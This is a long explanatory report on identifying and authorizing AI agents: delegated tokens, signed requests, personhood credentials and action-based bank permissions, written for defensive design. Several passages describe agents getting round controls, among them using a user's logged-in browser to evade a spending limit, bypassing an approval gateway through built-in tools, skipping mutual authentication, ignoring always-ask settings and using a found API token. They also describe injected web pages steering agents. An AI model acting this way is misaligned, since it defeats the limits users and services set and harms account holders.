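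Trip Agent now wants a second agent, Fare Finder, to look for the cheapest train. If it copied its own token to Fare Finder, then Fare Finder could buy tickets too, and the log would name Trip Agent as the buyer. Instead, it asks the authorization server to exchange its token for one that covers only the search:

```
{
  "iss": "login.rail.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "fare-finder",
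           "act": { "sub": "trip-agent" } },
  "aud": "rail.example",
  "scope": "trains:search",
  "exp": "17:15",
  "jti": "token-20"
}
```

Fare Finder is the current actor, and the inner `act` records which agent gave it the job. If a misleading web page leads Fare Finder to try to order a ticket, the rail site rejects the order because token-20 doesn't authorize purchases.

Attenuation is the rule that each handover of authority may narrow that authority but never widen it. If a token permits a set of actions *S*, up to a spending limit *L*, until a time *E*, then any token derived from it must satisfy *S*′ ⊆ *S*, *L*′ ≤ *L* and *E*′ ≤ *E*. The authorization server must check these limits, and South warns that chains of agents lack clear mechanisms for doing so.

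Attenuation also limits each token separately. If Trip Agent obtained a token with the full $80 limit for each of two helpers, both tokens would satisfy the rule, but the helpers could spend $160 between them. To prevent this, either the server has to split the $80 between the tokens, or the rail site has to count both helpers' purchases against a single $80 limit.

Trip Agent might still give Fare Finder a copy of its token. The server can guard against this by binding the token to a secret key that only Trip Agent holds. Trip Agent must then sign a fresh proof with that key for every request, so Fare Finder can't use the copy unless Trip Agent also hands over the key.

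### What each layer proves

The token names Trip Agent, but the authorization server needs to verify that the program requesting it is Trip Agent. Data centres use workload identity for this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, rates SPIFFE and related work as the most mature option. With SPIFFE, an issuing server checks a running program, including the machine and cloud account it runs on, and gives it a short-lived certificate. The same agent may run as thousands of copies, and each gets its own certificate without anyone registering it by hand.

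The certificate identifies the container that the program runs in, but not the AI model inside it. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out that somebody could swap the model for a malicious one while the agent's identity stayed valid. Workload identity also suits a company's own servers better than an agent on Ana's laptop, because Ana controls the laptop and could interfere with the check.

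Signed web requests give the rail site evidence about the sender before anyone logs in. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies the main scheme, Web Bot Auth, for the IETF. The travel company publishes its public keys at a web address. Trip Agent includes that address in each request and signs the request with the matching private key. The rail site fetches the public keys, checks the signature, and can then log, limit or block that address much as it would an IP address. Outsiders can't forge the signature as they can a user-agent string, and it works whichever cloud provider the travel company uses.

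A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key from that address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. If the address is a reserved location on the travel company's own domain, the rail site can at least link the keys to that domain. Anyone who captured a signed request could resend it until the signature expired. If the site has never managed to fetch the keys, under the draft it must not apply any policy to the claimed address, so an agent can't gain special treatment by making the lookup fail.

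| Layer | What it establishes in Ana's purchase | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identity (SPIFFE) | Which running program is asking | Which model it runs, and for whom |
| Signed request (Web Bot Auth) | Which published key signed the request | Whether any customer asked for it |
| Delegated token (OAuth) | Ana let Trip Agent buy a ticket for up to $80 | Whether this is the ticket she wanted |

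The rail site doesn't need all three. It could sell Ana's ticket on the token alone if it trusts its own authorization server to have identified Trip Agent. A signature is more useful for requests that involve no account, such as a timetable search.

### Where the standards stand

Token exchange has been an IETF standard since 2020, and Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single handover well. But the proposal for Ana's approval page, Dissanayaka and Senarath's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), has not been revised since August 2025 and expired on 26 February 2026. Expiry means that work on it lapsed, not that it was rejected.

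Two newer drafts address similar problems. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines user approval, key-bound tokens and attenuation without defining any new token fields. It leaves budgets to other systems, so the rail company would need its own way to enforce the $80 limit. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), whose authors include people from OpenAI, AWS and Okta, describes how to combine workload identity with OAuth and proposes no new protocol. Both drafts are individual proposals and carry no official weight at the IETF.

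IETF working groups are working on some of the parts. The OAuth group's document list for June 2026, IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*, includes a way for programs to log in to an authorization server with SPIFFE. It also includes Transaction Tokens, which carry the identities of the user and the program along a chain of requests and had reached the group's last call for comments. IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* describes these tokens as working within one trusted domain, such as a single company's systems. WIMSE, the working group on workload identity, had a draft for signing requests between programs, and Sheffer (2026) updated it in April. Web Bot Auth is also a working-group draft, last updated on 1 September 2026.

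The people writing these drafts don't agree on the foundations. According to IETF minutes (2026), one participant at an OAuth meeting on 1 June doubted that OAuth was the right base for agents and mentioned three deployments of an alternative called AAuth. Another, Bjorn Hjelm, complained that people were using different names for the same thing and proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem. No single group is responsible for the whole design either. Organisers of a proposed IETF group on agent communication refer questions of identity to WIMSE, authorization to the OAuth group, and MCP to the Linux Foundation, and they acknowledge in their IETF slides that they can't direct that work.

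The OpenID Foundation's white paper recommends replacing impersonation with delegation, but it is advice and not a specification. Otsuka and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, NIST had a concept paper with five areas of focus and no implementation guidance. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had started an agent standards initiative in February 2026.

Figures on use are sparse. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. In Baron's survey, 36% treated agents as separate identities, including organisations that did so for only some of their agents. Slides for the IETF list public implementations of Web Bot Auth in five programming languages, but nobody seems to have published the share of agent traffic that carries a signature.

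### Poppy

In October 2026 Meta and Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy. It combines several of these parts into one package for consumers. Shopify, Stripe and Walmart were among the companies that joined them at the start.

If the rail company adopted Poppy, it would publish a file at a fixed address on its website, `/.well-known/poppy.json`. The file lists the permissions an agent may ask for, where users log in, and any APIs or company agent that the visiting agent can use. Trip Agent would read it and might search for trains without a login. Before buying, it would send Ana to the rail company's page to log in through OAuth and choose what to allow. The website of the Personal Agent Protocol describes settings for a hotel that range from blocking all agents, to letting any agent search for rooms, to letting an agent do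 everything its user can. Poppy also lets a company keep shared logins, where the agent logs in with the user's email and password.

In October, *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker by poppy.md, listed read-only and write access as the only options customers had in the first draft. Version 1.0, which Sierra released on 13 November, allows narrower permissions. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the release, gives the example of a company that has separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders and using saved addresses, and marks changes to orders as irreversible. Signed approvals, and payments tied to an approval, were still on the roadmap. So Ana could let Trip Agent search without letting it buy, but version 1.0 had no standard way to tie the payment to the $74 ticket she approved.

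Version 1.0 is on for everyone who uses Meta's agent Muse and for every merchant on Shopify, according to *Bret Taylor*, a page of announcements from Sierra's co-founder. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Visa, had signed up as design partners. On 17 November, Park found that the files of three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury all followed version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0. An agent that supported only 1.0 couldn't have used them. Four sites are a small sample, but Shopify generates these files automatically, so its other shops probably had the same problem that day.

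The services that Sierra calls live also vary. At Mercury, an agent can read balances and request transfers, but the company sends a transfer only after it passes the account's own approval rules. Turkish Airlines comes closest to Ana's example. Agents can look up fares and existing bookings, and the user approves any payment before it is made, but the airline was still developing a way to complete a purchase without leaving the conversation. Synchrony, a lender, was only exploring what it might do. These examples don't show how many purchases agents have made through Poppy.

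Hong reports that Meta pointed to Poppy when asked whether Muse could keep offering financial help if more banks blocked agents. Mercury's arrangement partly supports that answer because it lets an agent request a transfer but not decide whether to make it. It doesn't address JPMorgan's concern about agents that log in with a customer's password and never mention Poppy.

### Payment schemes

Even if the rail site accepts Trip Agent's token, somebody still has to charge Ana's card. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is based on the argument that existing payment systems assume a person is buying directly and can't reliably check an agent's identity or its authority to pay, which leaves it unclear who is liable. *How does agentic commerce work*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, divides the problem into three parts. The merchant needs to know which agent is asking, the payment provider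 needs proof that the user authorised the purchase, and the agent needs a way to pay without seeing the card number.

No single scheme does all of this across the web. According to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), Visa's TAP proves an agent's identity, UCP and ACP handle shopping and payment, and Poppy covers whether, and how far, the customer has let this agent use this account. In Ana's purchase, TAP could show the rail site that Trip Agent is the buyer, and Poppy could show that Ana had let it into her account. Visa is one of Poppy's design partners, which suggests that it doesn't see the two as rivals. But the schemes overlap, and poppy.md expects some of them to merge or fade, so a small rail company that chose one early might have to replace it.

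### Agents that don't identify themselves

Because signing is voluntary, a missing signature is poor evidence that a person sent a request. Suppose agents send a share *a* of a site's requests and sign a share *s* of those. Agents then send a share *a*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *as*) of the unsigned requests. If agents send 20% of all requests and sign 30% of theirs, they send 15% of the unsigned ones. If they sign 90%, that falls to 2.4%, but this remainder includes all the agents that are hiding what they are.

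Meunier and Major's scheme is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests", and it leaves each site to decide how to treat everyone else. An operator with a bad reputation can drop its address and start again under a new one. A site can make this less useful by giving unfamiliar addresses low limits until they have a record.

An agent that identifies itself is also easier to refuse, which adds to the incentive to disguise it. Poppy's designers argue that companies already waste effort detecting agents, that agents waste effort avoiding detection, and that this can't last. They offer agents faster and more dependable access in return for declaring themselves. That is a reasonable bargain when a company grants something useful, but Poppy also lets a company grant nothing, in which case the incentive to disguise an agent remains.

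An agent can get around its token's limits if it can also use its user's login. Suppose the rail site rejects Trip Agent's order for the $95 seat because it exceeds the $80 limit. If Trip Agent can also operate the browser in which Ana is logged in, it can buy the seat there. South observes that agents operating a visual interface bypass the controls that services build into their APIs. Poppy has a partial remedy, in which the agent's browser proves which Poppy session it belongs to and the company applies that session's permissions on every page. But an agent can avoid those permissions by using Ana's existing session. For the limit to hold, Ana has to keep Trip Agent out of her own browser, or the rail site has to restrict what her login can do.

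### A valid token for the wrong train

Trip Agent might buy a $74 ticket for Saturday when Ana needs to travel on Friday. The purchase would pass every check because the token permits buying a ticket but doesn't specify the day. Better identification wouldn't prevent this mistake. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can respond differently to identical inputs, so a credential that identifies an agent can't guarantee how it will behave.

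IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (draft, March 2026) proposes that a permission carry the user's original intent and the conditions under which the agent may act. If the permission included "travel on Friday, arrive by noon", the rail site could reject the Saturday ticket, but it couldn't check a condition like "a train that won't be crowded". If Trip Agent writes the conditions and puts "Saturday" because it misunderstood Ana, the site will enforce the mistake unless she notices it on the approval page.

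Another answer is to have Ana approve the purchase itself. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes a software kit for Poppy's first draft that supports this. The company proposes an action, the person approves that exact version, and the agent then confirms it. If the fare rose from $74 to $79 after Ana approved it, she would presumably have to approve the new version, even though both prices are under $80.

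This would catch the Saturday ticket if Ana read what she was approving, but South expects people to face thousands of such requests as agents multiply. Otsuka and colleagues also doubt that approvals sent to a user's phone can keep up with autonomous agents. Approving broad permissions in advance avoids the interruptions but gives an agent more authority than any one task needs. This tradeoff is mild for Ana, who buys few train tickets and can read each confirmation. It is much worse for an agent that makes hundreds of small changes a day to a company's records, because nobody could usefully confirm each one.

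### Cancelling a chain

At 4:30 pm Ana decides to drive and withdraws her approval. If the rail site checks only the tokens' signatures and expiry times, Fare Finder can keep searching until 5:15 pm and Trip Agent can still buy a ticket until 6:00 pm.

The rail site could check every token with the authorization server before accepting it. Cancellation would work at once, but the site would depend on that server for every agent's request. Short-lived tokens are a compromise. If each lasted five minutes and the server refused to renew any of them after Ana's decision, all access would end within five minutes, however many agents were in the chain. The OAuth group is also working on a Token Status List, which shows whether tokens are still valid. The rail site could keep a copy, and a cancellation would take effect when it next fetched the list. For short-lived tokens or the status list to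 end Fare Finder's access, the server must have a record that token-20 came from token-19.

This is manageable while one server issues every token. Suppose Fare Finder also searches coach fares and gets a token from a coach company's server. The rail company cannot cancel that token, and the coach company may never learn that Ana has changed her mind. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying chains of several handovers, and they doubt that engineering alone will solve the problem. Newer drafts are more optimistic. The IETF draft *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* combines existing OAuth extensions to cover several handovers across organisations and include evidence of the user's consent, but it is an untested first version written by individuals. Until something like it works, the safest course for Trip Agent's makers is to keep chains short and let only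 the first agent spend money.

Long tasks make this harder. If Ana asks Trip Agent to watch fares for a month, it needs to renew its access many times while she isn't looking, so a forgotten permission can remain valid long after she stops wanting the ticket. An end date that renewals can't extend would limit how long the permission lasts.

The rail site also needs a rule for when it can't fetch the latest list of cancelled tokens. It could reasonably fail open for searches, accepting a token checked against an hour-old list, and fail closed for ticket sales, refusing them until it has a new list.

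## Would proof of being human settle the matter?

A delegated token helps a service only with agents that present one. The reverse strategy is to treat every requester as possibly automated until it proves that a person is behind it, so the service fails closed for anyone without proof. This can limit how many accounts one person opens, which helps against large numbers of fake users. But it can't show who sent a later request, because a person can provide the proof and then let an agent use the session.

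### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) set out the strategy in detail as a response to AI. It built on anonymous credentials, an idea from the 1980s, and on "proof-of-personhood" systems that were already running, such as Idena and Worldcoin (now World). A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The design relied on AI systems being unable, as of 2024, to pass as people offline or to break modern cryptography. That cryptography depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard, so an issuer would need to be able to replace it if somebody solved them.

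The issuer, which might be a government department, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already had a credential from it, for example by inspecting a passport. In one common construction, the applicant's phone then generates a long random secret *s* and sends the issuer only *H*(*s*), where *H* is a hash function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The issuer adds *H*(*s*) to its list of enrolled people.

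When the holder joins a forum, the phone uses a secret *s* to compute a pseudonym *N* = *H*(*s*, forum). It sends *N* with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that the phone has an *s* for which *H*(*s*) is on the issuer's list and *N* = *H*(*s*, forum). A second attempt to join produces the same *N*, so the forum can refuse it, and a banned user can't return under a new name. The same person has a different pseudonym on a dating site, and nobody without *s* can match the two, even if both sites and the issuer pool their records.

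Adler and colleagues propose limiting each person to one credential per issuer, so a forum that accepts four issuers might let one person open four accounts. A single worldwide issuer would limit fake accounts more tightly, but they think it would give one institution too much power.

Proof of being human would help the forum a great deal, because someone who wanted 10,000 fake members would need credentials from thousands of real people. It would help the bank much less, because the bank has already checked its customer's identity and the plumber's $400 comes from one real customer with one account.

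### World ID

The largest system of this kind is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. (*Personhood credentials*, three of whose authors worked at OpenAI, discloses the connection and says it doesn't endorse World ID.) Users can take a selfie, submit a government ID, or have their iris scanned by a device called an "Orb". Each company that uses World ID decides which level of verification to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). *Personhood credentials* had already warned that AI could fake selfie checks, so a service that accepts a selfie gets much weaker evidence that a user is human than one that requires the Orb.

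World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By April 2026 it had about 17.9 million, or about two in every thousand people worldwide, with some 1.1 million of them in North America. In October 2026 World released its identity app in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that the strongest level of verification still requires a visit to an Orb. A shop that turned away everyone without one of these credentials would lose nearly all its customers. Companies have mostly chosen narrower uses. Tinder lets users show that a real person is behind a profile, and World offers artists a tool for reserving concert tickets for verified people.

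### Approved devices and fingerprints

Most services rely on weaker proofs that their customers already have. One is device attestation, in which a chip in a phone or laptop holds a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The chip signs a statement that the device is a genuine model, and sometimes that nobody has modified its software. This shows that an approved device took part, but an agent could be running on that device, and one person could own 500 of them. Adler and colleagues find that even purpose-built security keys aren't scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to different people.

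A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The site keeps the public key, and the user's device or password manager keeps the private one. At login the site sends a random number, and the device signs it once the user has touched a button or unlocked the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The signed reply includes one marker for "user presence", such as a touch, and another for "user verification", such as a fingerprint.

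The site relies on the device to set these markers correctly. A software-only passkey program can set both without anyone touching the device. A site can rule this out by requiring attestation, but passkeys that sync between devices usually don't provide it.

| Proof | What it establishes | When a person last had to be there |
|---|---|---|
| Device attestation | An approved device took part | Never |
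| Passkey with a touch | Someone touched the device | At that login or approval |
| Passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN | Someone who can unlock the device did so | At that login or approval |
| Personhood credential | A real person enrolled with this issuer | At enrolment or the last renewal |

### After the check

Suppose the bank requires a passkey and a personhood credential at login. The customer provides both, tells an agent to pay the plumber, and leaves the room. Like a password, both proofs apply only to the login, not to the $400 payment the agent then makes.

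Adler and colleagues accept this limitation. Someone could hand a verified dating account to an agent and have it run a romance scam, but they argue that one such account does less harm than hundreds. They concede that a dating site that bans agents would struggle to notice a handover after sign-up, and suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours. The site would then have to recognise agents by their behaviour again, which the credential was supposed to make unnecessary.

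Asking for proof at each sensitive action narrows the gap. DocuSign is testing World ID as a way to confirm that a real person is behind a signature, and Axios reports that Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools to verify that a person approved an AI system's action. But responding to these prompts takes time. If an agent's job involves 40 actions and each proof takes ten seconds, a customer who has to approve every action spends almost seven minutes on prompts. If the bank asks only about payments, and two of the actions are payments, the customer spends 20 seconds.

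The proof also has to cover the particular payment. A passkey prompt normally shows the site's name but not the payee or the amount, so a customer who approves it could be approving $400 to the plumber or $4,000 to a stranger. The bank can fix this by showing both details on the customer's phone before asking for the fingerprint, but it is then checking that the account holder consents to the payment as well as that a human is present.

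### Vouching for an agent

A service can also let verified people vouch for their agents. Adler and colleagues proposed letting an agent prove that it acts for a real person without naming that person. The service could suspend the person's credential if the agent caused harm, and could tell when several agents belonged to the same person. Someone who wanted to sue would still need a name, which the credential doesn't supply.

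World built a version of this, AgentKit, and released it as a beta in March 2026. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes it as a way for verified people to delegate their World ID to agents. In Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, the agents "borrow a person's humanity". Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents to use, explains its own set-up in Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity*:

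1. The agent's operator has an iris scan at an Orb, once.
2. The operator registers a cryptocurrency wallet in a directory called AgentBook, which links the wallet to a verified person.
3. Before each browser session, the agent signs a message with the wallet's key. The message includes the web address it is for and soon expires, so nobody can reuse it later.
4. Browserbase checks the signature and the directory, then gives the agent a "Verified" browser that its bot-protection partners recognise.

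If the proof is missing or invalid, an agent that has paid still gets a standard browser, and Browserbase doesn't tell it that the check failed. This default falls between failing open and failing closed, because the agent loses only the better browser.

The proof shows only that the agent can use a wallet that a verified person once registered, though Browserbase presents it as evidence that a real human is behind the agent. The person who registered the wallet may be asleep or may have lost control of it. World later opened AgentKit to individuals who use agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw. They set it up by generating an API key and linking the agent, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*. Another program that found this key in a file, as the PocketOS agent found a Railway token, might be able to pass as backed by the same person.

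Ramil and colleagues propose a narrower grant. The person signs a credential that names the agent and what it may do, and that expires at a set time unless the person revokes it sooner. This is close to a delegated token, but the person gives up some privacy because the credential contains their identifier, which two sites could compare unless the person used a different one at each.

One-account-per-person limits are hard to apply to agents themselves. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an agent has no body to make it unique, so a scheme would have to define it by its model, its operator and its claimed capabilities. An operator can copy an agent or change its model in minutes, so it makes more sense to count the people behind agents. The same paper cites an experiment in which agents that were supposed to authenticate each other occasionally agreed to skip the step. A service should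 therefore enforce authentication in ordinary software rather than leave it to an agent's judgement.

### People without a credential

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite, so a credential based on passports would exclude them. They propose having several kinds of issuer and requiring the credential only for extra features, not for the basic service. An iris scan needs no documents, but it needs one of World's Orbs nearby. In April 2026 World planned to put most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles within about ten minutes of an Orb, but people in countries that have banned the scans would still be excluded.

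Adler and colleagues also expect honest owners to verify their agents, which would make an unverified agent look suspicious. This works only if the proof is easy to get. As long as only two people in a thousand have a World ID, not having one is little reason for suspicion. If World ID were widely adopted, services would be more suspicious of anyone without one, including refugees and people who had lost their phones. The same is true of anonymous rate-limited credentials.

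### Regulators, issuers and tracking

Zero-knowledge proofs protect people when they use a credential but not when they enrol, and regulators have objected mainly to what happens at enrolment. In November 2025 Thailand ordered Tools for Humanity to delete 1.2 million iris scans (The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data*). Kenya's regulator confirmed that the company had deleted Kenyans' biometric data after a High Court ruling (OECD's *Worldcoin Ordered to Delete Biometric Data Collected from Kenyans* (2026)).

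World pays people in cryptocurrency to have their eyes scanned, and the Philippine regulator held that such payment undermines consent, according to Biometric Update's *Philippines privacy authority orders halt to World biometrics processing*. Spain has gone less far. Its regulator issued a preventive warning in February 2026, days before a planned relaunch in Barcelona, but did not find a violation, according to PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks*.

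Colombia ordered World to close permanently in October 2025, when nearly two million people had registered there (Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*). The order became final on 18 June 2026, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure*. The order also required the company to delete its iris codes. This creates a problem for the credential, because an issuer that uses irises to enforce one credential per person has to keep something to compare new scans with. Once it has deleted a Colombian's code, it presumably can't tell whether that person has enrolled before.

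Other issuers face similar risks. Yoti, a digital identity company, decided to halt its app in Spain on 10 September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometric data. Existing users could keep the app but would get no more updates (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). A service can protect itself by accepting several issuers, but each additional issuer lets one person hold more credentials.

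The credential doesn't prevent ordinary tracking either. Adler and colleagues concede that sites can still link a person's visits through the browser, and that a dishonest site could trick users into uploading an identity document to "renew" their credential. An issuer could also secretly create credentials for people who don't exist. Sites would struggle to notice, because an invented person's proof looks the same as a real person's, so Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits.

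### Rented credentials

If one credential could verify any number of accounts, Adler and colleagues would expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the accounts to AI systems. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA. One estimate Adler and colleagues cite puts the underground market for registering accounts at between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022, so its size is very uncertain. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of rented personhood credentials.

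Limiting the number of accounts per credential makes it more expensive to open many accounts with rented credentials. Suppose a credential costs $20 to rent. With no limit, $20 would be enough to open 10,000 forum accounts, but with a limit of one account per credential, they would cost $200,000. This would deter many spammers, but not someone who needed only one account to receive a stolen $5,000.

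World wants its credential to be hard to pass around, with any sharing done as explicit delegation, according to Dock's *Inside World ID*, a summary of a talk on the system's design. That may stop people from copying a credential, but not from taking money to approve a stranger's requests. Someone who had an iris scanned for the money might be willing to do this too. Repeating the scan wouldn't expose the arrangement, because the credential's real owner would be the one scanned each time.

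## How should permissions work when the requester stays unidentified?

A service can give requesters it can't identify their own permission level, with enough rights for everyday tasks but too few to do lasting damage. It can judge each request by its effects and whether they can be undone, and ask the account holder to confirm the riskier ones. In tests, rules of this kind stopped most attacks on AI agents but also blocked some legitimate work. Confirmation is the weakest part, because people approve most of the requests they see, including dangerous ones.

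### A third class of requester

A bank can class requesters as confirmed people, declared agents or unidentified, and set stricter conditions for the first two than if it had to label everyone "human" or "bot". A requester counts as a confirmed person only for an action the customer has just confirmed, for example with a fingerprint on a phone screen that shows the payee and the amount. A requester counts as a declared agent if it presents a token that names the agent and lists what the customer has let it do. Anyone else with a valid login is unidentified.

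Being unidentified is not grounds for suspicion, because most unidentified requesters will be customers at their own keyboards. Others will be agents in customers' browsers and the occasional thief. All unidentified requesters have the same permissions, so an agent gains nothing by imitating a customer's typing. It can gain permissions by identifying itself as an agent, which reduces its incentive to hide.

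Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose in *Overlaying Governance* that agents act only on delegated authority. A bank can enforce this rule only on agents that identify themselves as agents, so its limits on unidentified requesters must also restrict the agents that don't.

Customers lose some of what a login gives them today. Someone who has lost the phone they use for confirmation could still see their balance and make small payments to familiar payees, but might have to visit a branch to pay anyone new.

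### Permission set by the action

The harm from wrongly admitting a requester depends mostly on the action requested, so the action should determine how much proof the bank requires. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" that sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. The gate blocks dangerous actions outright, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person.

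*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) gives a working example from scientific computing. By default, its coding agents read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because doing so could change their permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

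Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, turns the idea into a score. Each action gets a value from 0 to 1 for irreversibility (*R*), for how widely it could do damage (*D*) and for the sensitivity of the data (*S*). The action needs approval if

*w*₁*R* + *w*₂*D* + *w*₃*S* > *θ*

where the operator chooses the weights and the threshold *θ*. Suppose a bank weights the three equally and sets *θ* to 0.5. A payment to a new payee, with values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, scores 0.7 and needs approval. But an action that nobody can undo, with values of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, scores only 0.4 and goes ahead. A bank that worries about irreversible losses might do better with a separate rule for them than with an average.

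Somebody also has to classify every action as reversible or not, and the answer can depend on what happens next. A bank can change a customer's address back, but it can't recall a new card it has already posted to a thief at the new address.

### Four actions on one bank account

This table applies both ideas to a customer's account. A known payee is one the customer has paid before.

| Action | Confirmed person | Declared agent | Unidentified |
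|---|---|---|---|
| Read balance | Show it. The customer asked. | Show it if the grant covers reading. The customer chose to allow this. | Show it, but hide full account details. A leak does little harm, and most who ask are customers. |
| Change address | Change it and notify the old address. A fraudster may have coached the customer. | Save a draft for the customer to confirm. Few tasks need this, and a thief could redirect a new card. | Change nothing until the customer confirms. A thief could redirect a new card. |
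| Pay a known payee | Pay at once. The customer has seen the payee and the amount. | Pay within the grant's limit. The customer set it in advance. | Pay up to a daily total, and ask the customer to confirm anything above it. The payee is familiar, but the amount may be wrong. |
| Pay a new payee | Pay, but hold large sums for a day. A fraudster may have talked the customer into it. | Prepare the payment for the customer to confirm. A misleading web page may have supplied the payee. | Send nothing until the customer confirms. A thief would try this first, and the bank may not get the money back. |

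With a daily limit of $500, an unidentified requester can pay the plumber $400 if the customer has paid that plumber before. If not, the customer's phone shows the payee and the amount for the customer to confirm. Confirming moves the requester into the first column for that payment only, so an agent in the same browser is unidentified again when it makes the next payment.

A test of *aiAuthZ*, a gateway that checks agents' actions from a separate machine, shows how an outright refusal in the bottom row could block legitimate requests. On simulated banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven actions that served an attacker, but also one genuine first payment to a new payee. A bank that asked the customer instead could have let that payment through.

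### Delay and undo on every interface

A delay protects an account only if it applies to every route to the action. Railway's 48-hour undo covered its dashboard but not its API, and PocketOS's agent used the API. Railway's dashboard also has "staged changes", which let users review a list of their edits before any of them takes effect. Abdelwahab sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A bank could show a new address or payee as pending in its app, whether the request came through the app, the website or a connected program.

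Some harm can't be undone. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a refund can make up for a purchase but not for a disclosure of private data. Cancelling an agent's credential doesn't stop a request the agent has already submitted, so a bank, for example, also has to be able to cancel the pending payment.

### Approval at the resource

Many agents have their own approval prompts, but a service that relies on those prompts depends on software it doesn't control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested the permission settings of commercial agents. Anthropic's Claude created an email draft without asking, although it was set to always ask. In Claude Cowork, an old task kept its permission to delete files when the user restarted it, contrary to the on-screen warning.

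Agents can also bypass an external check. In tests of *aiAuthZ* with two agent products, the model used the product's built-in tools if they were left on, and never went through the gateway.

A bank avoids both problems by enforcing approval in its own payment system. It holds the payment, shows it to the customer in the bank's app and releases it only after the customer confirms. Muruaga ties each approval to a hash, a short code computed from the exact action, its details and the session. If the customer approves $400 to the plumber and the agent then submits $4,000, the codes don't match and the payment fails. The hash guards against a problem noted in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), where the system carries out a different action from the one the user approved. Each approval also works only once.

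Every service has to build this itself and needs a way to reach the customer that the agent can't use. A bank usually has an app, but a small shop may have only the customer's email address, and the agent may be able to read that inbox.

### Short-lived, narrow grants

Agents that declare themselves need limits too. Railway's newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk, and lets the user choose which projects the tool can reach. Ibrahim and Li's grants can carry conditions, such as expiring after ten seconds or letting an agent edit proposals but not budgets.

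A narrow permission can become broad by the time it reaches the service. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential with only a general "send mail" permission. The mail server accepts the credential as valid and would also send the summary to Bob. The server has to receive the limits on recipient and content, or something else has to enforce them first.

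Narrow grants are difficult to set in advance because an agent often learns what it needs only after starting work. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting it explore with limited access first, then asking the user once for whatever the chosen plan requires. A banking agent could begin with read-only access and request a payment grant after it has found the plumber's invoice, though each extra request takes some of the user's attention.

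### Budgets for a whole session

A service that judges each action separately can miss harm caused by a combination of them. In the bank's case, a change of address and an order for a replacement card are both ordinary, but together they send a card to a new address. Auth0's *Agents Can Either Be Useful or Secure* makes the same point about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker use a malicious email to extract company files through steps that were each permitted.

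Muruaga's system keeps a history of the session and a list of forbidden pairs of actions, and it refuses any action that would complete a pair. Muruaga proves that if every forbidden outcome requires at least one pair on the list, no sequence of permitted actions can produce such an outcome, because the system would have refused the second action in the pair. The proof also assumes that the system checks actions one at a time. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass before the history recorded either.

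Rules that forbid pairs of actions miss some longer attacks. An agent might read a confidential file, copy it into an internal document and then send that document to a colleague, without completing any forbidden pair. The system can also forbid ordered sequences of three or more actions, and these rules caught this attack in Muruaga's tests.

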